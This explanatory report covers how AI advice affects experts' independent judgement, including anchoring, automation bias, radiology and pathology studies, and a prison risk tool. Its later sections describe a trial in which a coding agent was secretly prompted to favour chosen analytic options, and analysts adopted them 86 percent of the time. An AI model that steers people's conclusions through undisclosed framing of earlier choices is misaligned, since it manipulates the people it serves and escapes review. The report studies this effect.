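# How AI assistance affects analysts' independent judgement, and which practices protect it

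## What is independent judgement, and why do organisations want it from analysts?

Independent judgement is a conclusion that a person reaches from the evidence, either before seeing someone else's conclusion or without being influenced by it. A radiologist who reads a scan before opening a colleague's report is judging independently. So is a radiologist who reads the report first, then checks the scan and would have reached the same view anyway, though it is hard for anyone, including the radiologist, to be sure of that. Psychologists have studied for half a century how irrelevant numbers and other people's opinions influence judgement. The subject now matters more in practice because AI assistants can give professionals a finished answer before they have begun to think.

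In this report, an analyst is anyone paid to turn incomplete evidence into an assessment that other people act on. This includes intelligence officers, doctors reading scans, credit analysts, policy advisers and researchers. *AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes how decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service to reduce uncertainty. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a hospital patient or a bank's lending committee similarly lacks the time, access or training to examine the evidence first-hand.

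Analysts may in turn delegate some of their work to AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analysts. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis promised that the tools would help draft key judgements but would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to add them to all of its analytic platforms within two years. However, drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from forming it. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) argues that analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and may accept it uncritically when short of time. Pfaff raises this as a concern and does not measure it.

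### Questions with an answer key, and judgement calls

Some of an analyst's questions have a checkable answer. A biopsy shows whether a lesion is malignant, and waiting a year shows whether a borrower defaults in that time. Other questions are judgement calls, where the evidence leaves more than one defensible option and there is no single correct answer to check against. Examples include choosing between two reasonable methods of valuing a company and deciding which of several threats a minister's briefing should lead with.

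Forecasts fall between the two. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. No single event can prove such a forecast wrong, but an organisation can score a hundred of them together by checking how often the predicted events happened.

An experimenter can count how often people followed the AI into error only if the questions have an answer key; otherwise, the experiment shows only that people changed their answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that undue deference is harder to detect where there is no answer key and may matter more there. People may also be more swayed by advice on such questions. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of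 advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people took more advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, at least when they had no particular reason to think the adviser good or bad. The subjective or uncertain category only loosely matches judgement calls, since it included stock forecasts, which can eventually be checked.

### Anchoring and automation bias

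Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later estimate, beyond what the information in it justifies. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

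People can also anchor on their own early work. In a second experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order; the true answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted too little from the partial result. This kind of anchoring matters for any practice that asks analysts to commit to a view at the outset.

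Expertise gives limited protection. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time. The true value fell outside the range in about 30 percent of problems, and sophisticated participants made the same error as naive ones. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this at least partly to anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

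Unlike the wheel of fortune, which carried no information about the United Nations, an AI's answer usually carries some information about the question. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of someone bidding for a four-bedroom house, who does well to start from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. It is sensible for people to move their estimates towards those of an adviser with a good record, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. To show anchoring on AI advice, a study has to show that people moved their estimates further than the adviser's record warranted.

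Analysts show automation bias when they accept an automated system's output, including its errors, instead of examining the evidence and reasoning for themselves. Anchoring is different because an anchored analyst may examine all the evidence and still end up too close to the suggestion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues as an example of automation bias. Prescribing errors rose by 56.9 percent when the support system wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for a patient.

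### Two ways to go wrong with advice

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, such as when a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, such as when a doctor overrides a correct AI warning. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A person may distrust a tool and still accept its answer to save time. Both terms describe what a person did, while anchoring and automation bias are possible reasons for it.

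Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Collins found that in one set of experiments on predicting students' grades, whenever a condition led to people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, they also followed fewer of its right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. A practice that looks protective can even do harm. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an analyst accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, making 18 errors. The analyst's employer then introduces a warning label. The analyst now accepts only 9 of the wrong answers, but also only 70 of the right ones, making 19 errors. The label would still look like a success in a study that reported only how many wrong answers the analyst accepted.

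Debiasing is any training, procedure or tool design meant to reduce a known error of judgement; the warning label is an example. ODNI's standards require US intelligence analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias" and to stay alert to the influence of existing judgements. To help them do this, their services teach structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures such as listing rival hypotheses.

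When people work with AI, the order of work is the simplest thing to change. A person can record a judgement before seeing the AI's (judge-first) or after seeing it (advice-first). Agudo and colleagues report that public bodies typically use the advice-first order, in which an official sees the system's assessment and then confirms or changes it.

### Measuring how far people move

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

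weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst first puts the chance of a coup at 40 percent, sees an AI's figure of 80 percent, and settles on 60 percent. The analyst has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted it outright.

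People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an adviser's. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which covered 17,296 participants, people moved 32 percent of the distance when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Averaging two independent estimates usually beats either one, so it would be reasonable to move about halfway, a weight of 0.5, towards an adviser roughly as good as oneself. By that standard, people usually move too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two of the proposed explanations, which are that people anchor on their own first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. People seem to give advice from AI a similar weight. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*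 (2026), the weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

The measure has limitations. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the denominator is tiny and the ratio becomes unstable, which is presumably why the forecasting experiment left out gaps below five units. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people overshot the advice in about 6 percent of cases, and researchers commonly record such cases as a weight of 1. The formula also needs a first estimate, so it cannot be applied to an analyst who sees the AI's answer before forming one.

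More importantly, the weight does not measure whether the analyst was wise to change the estimate. If the best available estimate of the coup risk was 80 percent, the analyst who moved from 40 to 60 percent should have moved further. If it was 45 percent, following the advice increased the analyst's error from 5 points to 15.

### What independence adds to a group

The oldest argument for independence is that a group whose members make unrelated errors can be more accurate than any one of them. If three analysts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If all three instead copy one source that is right 70 percent of the time, they always give the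 same answer, and the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

A majority vote among three analysts loses all the benefit of combining their judgements if two of them copy the same source. Those two always agree, so they always form the majority, and the third analyst's vote never changes the outcome.

| | Majority is right | All three agree | When all three agree, they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
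| Nobody copies | 78.4% | 37% | 92.7% |
| Two copy one source | 70% | 58% | 84.5% |
| All three copy it | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The last column shows that managers also lose a way to tell which cases deserve another look, which may matter more to them than the drop in accuracy. When analysts work independently, a unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time and a two-to-one answer only 70 percent, so a manager can recheck the split decisions. Once everyone copies, every answer is unanimous. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel looks the same from outside whether its members are all right or all wrong, and that shared errors make it more common for all to be wrong, a problem that grows when many organisations consult the same few models. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed a similar problem with evidence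 in general, which is that redundant inputs lower accuracy while raising people's confidence.

The arithmetic comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that requires judges who do better than chance. If three independent analysts are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35 percent of the time. The theorem also requires a right answer, so it does not apply to judgement calls. For those, several independent views are useful because they show a decision-maker the range of defensible options.

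The theorem does not imply that independent analysts are always more accurate. If three analysts all copy an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, they do better than three independent analysts whose majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. But copying the AI discards anything the analysts knew that it did not. An organisation can try to keep both the AI's accuracy and the analysts' knowledge through independent aggregation, which means collecting human and AI judgements separately and combining them by a fixed rule.

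### Checking the machine and answering for the conclusion

Organisations also want a person to catch the machine's errors. Laws and policy guidance on automated decisions commonly call for a person as a safeguard, as Agudo and colleagues describe, but the safeguard works only if that person has the skill, time and freedom to disagree. Their main example is RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

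The low rate of disagreement does not by itself prove that officials accepted ratings without scrutiny. Most ratings may have been low-risk ones that officials were right to accept, and a high-risk rating gives only a probability, so a prisoner's good conduct does not prove it wrong. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on the tool and reproduced its simple interface, which has one button to validate the rating and another to modify it. An official who works this way never states a separate view, so nobody can tell from the record whether the official agreed with the rating or merely went along with it.

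A check also depends on the checker's ability to do the task. Deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help, would weaken the check without any visible change in procedure. Some organisations may therefore want to reserve certain cases, hours or stages of a task for work without AI, called AI-free work.

Finally, someone must be able to defend the conclusion. After the faulty 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law in 2004 that led to formal analytic standards. Analysts must now separate information from assumptions and judgements, support each judgement with evidence and coherent reasoning, and explain any change from earlier assessments. McMahon (2024), a senior US government analyst, argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the human analyst must stay responsible for an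 AI-assisted assessment and be able to explain how the results came about. In McMahon's example, an AI summary of a surveillance report includes only that an espionage suspect drove "evasively". To defend that description, the analyst needs the underlying observations that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside.

This last demand is weaker than the other two. An analyst who saw the AI's answer first can still go back to the evidence, rebuild the argument and defend a conclusion. But however well they defend it, their answer adds nothing to a majority vote if it came from the same source as everyone else's.

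## How often do experts follow AI advice that is wrong?

To measure how often experts follow wrong AI advice, researchers need tasks with known correct answers. Much of the research on practising experts therefore comes from medicine, where a biopsy or two years of follow-up shows whether a patient had breast cancer at the time of a mammogram.

Researchers usually show experts cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is wrong on some of them. They either plant the errors or select cases that a real system got wrong. They compare the experts' answers with unaided answers, which come from a control group or from the same experts in a separate session. The sessions are usually several weeks apart, so that the experts have time to forget the cases.

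Researchers need the unaided answers because cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If radiologists misread 40 of 100 scans on which the AI was wrong, but would have misread 35 unaided, the advice added only five errors. Experts also sometimes give different answers when they judge the same case twice without AI. Researchers may attribute these changes to the advice unless some participants judge twice without it.

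### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The grades were BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was correct in all of the first 10 cases, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong in 12 of the other 40.

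| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without AI. They acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced group would have graded 60 percent correctly without AI, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 20.

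The figures do not predict clinical practice either. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. At the inexperienced group's rate, radiologists whose AI was wrong in 30 of every 100 cases would misgrade about 24 of those 30 mammograms. If the AI was wrong in 5 of every 100, they would misgrade about 4 of those 5. Radiologists could also follow errors at a different rate in practice, since they may check the AI less if they rarely catch it in an error and more when they are deciding about real patients.

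Evidence from actual screening is more reassuring. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists with AI support also detected more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The trial did not measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice, but any harm to detection from following it was smaller than the benefit of the AI.

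### Pathologists and a real AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts with a working AI whose errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells in a sample.

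In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate across the 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 harmful changes are about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, consistent with the 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

The 7 percent is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. The rate must be higher among the cases in which wrong advice could overturn a right answer. However, some of the experts' 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since nobody in the experiment made both estimates without it.

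A similar calculation for the mammography experiment gives an upper limit. The inexperienced radiologists misgraded about 80 percent of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, or 24 percent of all 40 test cases. For the very experienced radiologists, the share of all test cases was 16 percent. Both groups would have misgraded some of those mammograms without the AI. The gap between the two experiments is therefore much smaller than a comparison of 80 percent with 7 percent implies.

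The AI also helped the pathologists in a way that the count of 38 against 29 does not reflect. When they had no time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without AI and 11.7 with it. Most of the time they moved closer to the true percentage without crossing the 25 percent line, so the decision about sequencing did not change.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by adding a ten-second countdown to half of the images. The experts made harmful changes in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and the same number without it. However, they relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1.

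This may have been sensible, since the countdown raised the average error of their unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points but barely affected their assisted estimates. The harmful changes also led to larger errors under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance. A countdown on each image also poorly imitates a working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

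### False alarms and missed cancers

A 2026 eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham suggests that experts are more easily misled when an AI fails to flag something dangerous than when it flags something harmless. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten mammography readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

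On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the readers did better with AI than without it, correctly clearing 39 percent instead of 21 percent. The tool gives each mark a score from 0 to 100, and a low score may reassure readers who were already suspicious of the same spot. In one healthy case where the highest score was 35, the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six of ten without AI to two with it.

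Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern in 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, radiologists missed 39 cancers they had detected without it, and detected 16 they had missed. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. Overall, their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610, although a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

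The large share of cancers in the sample complicates the comparison. Without AI, the radiologists in the experiment cleared only 67 percent of the healthy women, whereas the radiologists who had originally screened the same women cleared 98 percent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the participants gradually realised how common cancer was in the sample and became quicker to flag it. The AI, which its users had calibrated for ordinary screening, brought them closer to their usual caution about recalling women. In an ordinary clinic, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, radiologists would have less excess suspicion for the AI to correct, so it could cause fewer missed cancers and prevent fewer false alarms.

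### Second readers who overrule the AI

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI takes the first reading. The study used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them, and randomly assigned each case to either the AI or one of five radiologists for the first reading. Four other radiologists then reviewed the first reader's marks and could accept or dismiss them, or add their own.

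The second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. Adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Most of this advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms. Telling second readers whether the first reading came from the AI or a colleague also raised their correction rate from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

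The AI's errors may have been easier to spot, so second readers were not necessarily more sceptical of machines in general. They corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms over benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those over benign masses. In 23 of the AI's 304 false alarms, two experts who later reviewed the marks could see no abnormality. The analysis accounted for whether a first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was. Sánchez describes an experiment that avoids this problem by giving physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whichever source they believed it came from.

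Second readers scrutinized the AI more, but final decisions were correct less often when the AI read first (80.8 percent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms than they could clear. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Sossavi and colleagues, whose affiliations include the AI's maker, Hera-MI, suggest that a different threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms.

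Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers left 233 of the 446 wrong first readings uncorrected. This does not measure automation bias, since the second readers never judged the same mammograms unaided and might have made many of the same errors anyway.

### Agreement rates in Catalonia's prisons

Organisations that use AI seldom know what their staff would have decided without it, so they can most easily report how often staff agree with the tool. For RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, Agudo and colleagues cite a 3.2 percent disagreement rate from a 2021 work by Saura and Aragó. An official in the Catalan justice department estimates in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the final rating matches the tool's in at least 95 percent of cases.

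Much of this agreement could arise without deference. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoners and assess them on up to 43 risk factors, and a formula calculates the risk level from those assessments. The level therefore partly reflects judgements that the staff have already made. The tool also tends towards low and medium ratings, according to *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of RisCanvi. If a tool and an official each rated 90 percent of prisoners as low or medium risk and 10 percent as high risk, for unrelated reasons, they would still agree on whether a prisoner is high-risk in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases.

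There are still some grounds to suspect that officials follow the tool when it is wrong. In ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a computer scientist who studies the tool, Castillo describes it as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If officials are stricter than the tool when they judge alone, they might be expected to raise its ratings fairly often. They would have had reason to, since Singh and Castillo (2026) found in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that 39 percent of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019 ended in a return to prison for a new crime. In a smaller set of releases, Dribia Data Research found that the full version of the tool had rated only 19 percent of reoffenders as high-risk.

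If those figures are typical, officials who change about 3 percent of ratings can have raised very few of the low and medium ratings given to people who later reoffended. This would be automation bias only if the officials would have recognised the risk without the tool. To find out, officials would have to rate a sample of prisoners before seeing the tool's scores.

### What experience protects against

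Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI that looks for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The radiologists had to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice does more damage in that order. The three radiologists at each level of experience together gave 30 ratings of false alarms.

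| Radiologists | False alarms rated "certainly not present", unaided | The same, with AI | Aneurysms found, unaided | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

The inexperienced radiologists became much less willing to rule out an aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms with AI, compared with 9 without it. They also gained the most from the AI, finding every aneurysm when they used it. The very experienced radiologists were just as ready to rule out the false alarms with AI as without it, but there were only three of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Dratsch and colleagues also found more bias among less experienced radiologists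 when the AI suggested too high a category. The bias measure averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

Experience appears to offer less protection when the AI fails to flag something. The radiologists who missed 39 cancers in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had each worked in breast imaging for more than five years. A plausible explanation is that a radiologist can check a false alarm by examining one spot, but has to search the whole image to notice an unflagged cancer. Experience makes it easier to judge the flagged spot, but it does not help the radiologist find an unflagged cancer if they cut the search short.

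More experienced experts may also follow less AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Only two of the 28 pathologists had under five years' experience. The scale measures movement towards both right and wrong advice, so the senior pathologists may have missed some good advice by relying less on the AI.

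Experts trained to use AI can still be misled by it. Sánchez summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions on three cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course made physicians harder to mislead.

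## Who decides when an analyst works with an AI agent and there is no right answer?

An analyst who chooses between two sound ways of measuring whether a farming programme worked has no later test to check that choice against, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist accepted a wrong suggestion. Such judgement calls make up a growing share of expert work because AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, increasingly do the coding and calculation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

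*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, tested that assumption. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, to analyse a data set with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommend a policy. Because the decisions had no right answer, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and measured how often the analysts chose the same one.

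### The task and the agent's instructions

The participants played the lead analyst of an invented farming cooperative called Greenfields. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Each participant had to give an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. Because farms had chosen whether to enrol, simply comparing those that joined with those that didn't could mislead. The keenest farmers may have signed up, and they might have done better anyway.

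*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes a study in which participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers used a hidden prompt to tell the agent which side to take on each decision, which they call its lean. They also told it to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants suspected that the agent had an assigned lean.

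### Five decisions, each with two defensible options

One decision for participants was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Yield per hectare makes sense if farms are short of land, while yield relative to costs makes sense if members care more about profit, since a farmer can increase the harvest by spending more on fertiliser. If a farm follows the advice, spends 2 percent more and harvests 5 percent more from the same fields, its yield per hectare rises by 5 percent, which is above the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar rises by only 2.9 percent.

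Participants also had to choose a method for comparing enrolled farms with the rest. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If yields rose by 8 percent on enrolled farms and 3 percent on the others, this method attributes the difference of 5 percentage points to the service, assuming that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity after accounting for recorded differences such as farm size. It assumes that the records capture every relevant difference between the groups. The data cannot fully verify either assumption, so a competent statistician could choose either method.

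The assessment could cover all members or only the enrolled farms. The board was considering a service for all members, which is a reason to estimate the effect on all of them. But the farms that enrolled may have been those with the most to gain, and no data exist on how the others would have responded to advice. Estimating the effect on the enrolled farms takes less guesswork and shows what the cooperative would lose by ending the service.

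Weighting raises a similar problem. Suppose that 90 small farms each gain 5 percent, while 10 large farms, which together grow half the crop, gain nothing. The average gain is 4.5 percent if every farm counts equally and 2.5 percent if farms count in proportion to their production. A cooperative has good reason to care about both the effect on a typical member, which the first figure measures, and the effect on the total harvest, which the second measures.

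The last decision was what to recommend. An estimate of 3.5 percent would fall within the board's loosely stated threshold, and a confidence interval from 1 to 6 percent could support an argument for either expansion or closure.

### How often the analysts followed the coin

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about 50 percent of the time, because the coin flips were independent of their own preferences.

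Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated four effects named in their publicly registered analysis plan. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the agent's lean had no effect.

| What the agent's lean might change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option participants chose on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
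| Which policy they recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86 percent are two measures of the same result. If the coin determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and participants would have decided the other 28 the same way regardless, the coin would match half of those 28 by chance. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86 decisions that match the coin.

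Inattention explains some of this. KIberblick reports that in 39 percent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even if the agent's side prevailed in all of those, it must also have prevailed in about 47 of every 61 decisions in which participants did engage, which is at least three-quarters. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so participants who did not ask were unlikely to hear the case for it.

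Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent opposed them. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7 percent switched when it agreed. That 60 percent rate probably rests on few decisions, though. The agent stated its position first in 77 percent of the 200 decisions, so a participant could have spoken first in about 46, and the coin would have set the agent against the participant in roughly half of those. With about two dozen cases, the true rate could easily be 40 or 80 percent. Taking a side in conversation is also a weaker commitment than working out a judgement and recording it, so the result does not settle whether judging first would help.

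According to IT之家, participants who were more experienced, better educated or less trusting of AI did not reliably resist the agent more, though a trial of 50 people could miss a moderate difference. Still, the result contrasts with the brain-scan experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted false alarms, and with a more recent observation of data scientists. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for the same hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the problem down and check the agent's output.

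A plausible reason for the contrast is that expertise helps data scientists recognise invalid solutions. When the agent proposes difference-in-differences and gives a sound reason for it, there is no error to recognise, and the expert has to think of the alternative unprompted.

The agent also brought large benefits. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get many more seriously flawed analyses.

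### Steering a conclusion through the steps before it

When the agent favoured a particular final recommendation, the effect was much less certain than when it favoured particular analytical choices. The p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1 to +35 points, so the trial is compatible with either no direct effect on the recommendation or a large one. The interval for recommending a policy that contradicts one's own estimate is even wider, roughly −5 to +51 points.

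One reason to expect a smaller effect at this stage is that participants already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold when they wrote their recommendations. If the estimate was 7 percent, an honest agent would have had few arguments for closing the service.

But the estimate itself depended on the earlier decisions. Take the invented cooperative in which 90 small farms harvest 5 percent more and ten large farms gain nothing, and suppose that the small farms spent 2 percent more to achieve this while the large farms' costs stayed the same. The average gain then depends on how the analyst measures and weights it:

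| | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Yield relative to operating costs | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Only one of the four combinations reaches the board's threshold of 3 to 4 percent. Without mentioning expansion, an agent could lead the analyst to recommend it by arguing for yield per hectare and equal weights. The analyst would reason correctly from the estimate to the recommendation, and a reviewer who checked the code and arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

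Something like this seems to have happened in the trial, where Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. Four coin flips had set the agent's leans, and the prediction used no information about the participants, their expertise or their reasoning.

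This evidence is weaker than the 86 percent figure. The prediction came from an exploratory analysis, and the four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants in each. The exact figure could change considerably in a second trial. The mechanism is less doubtful, because the agent's leans strongly affected the analytical decisions, which determine the estimate.

### What the participants said afterwards

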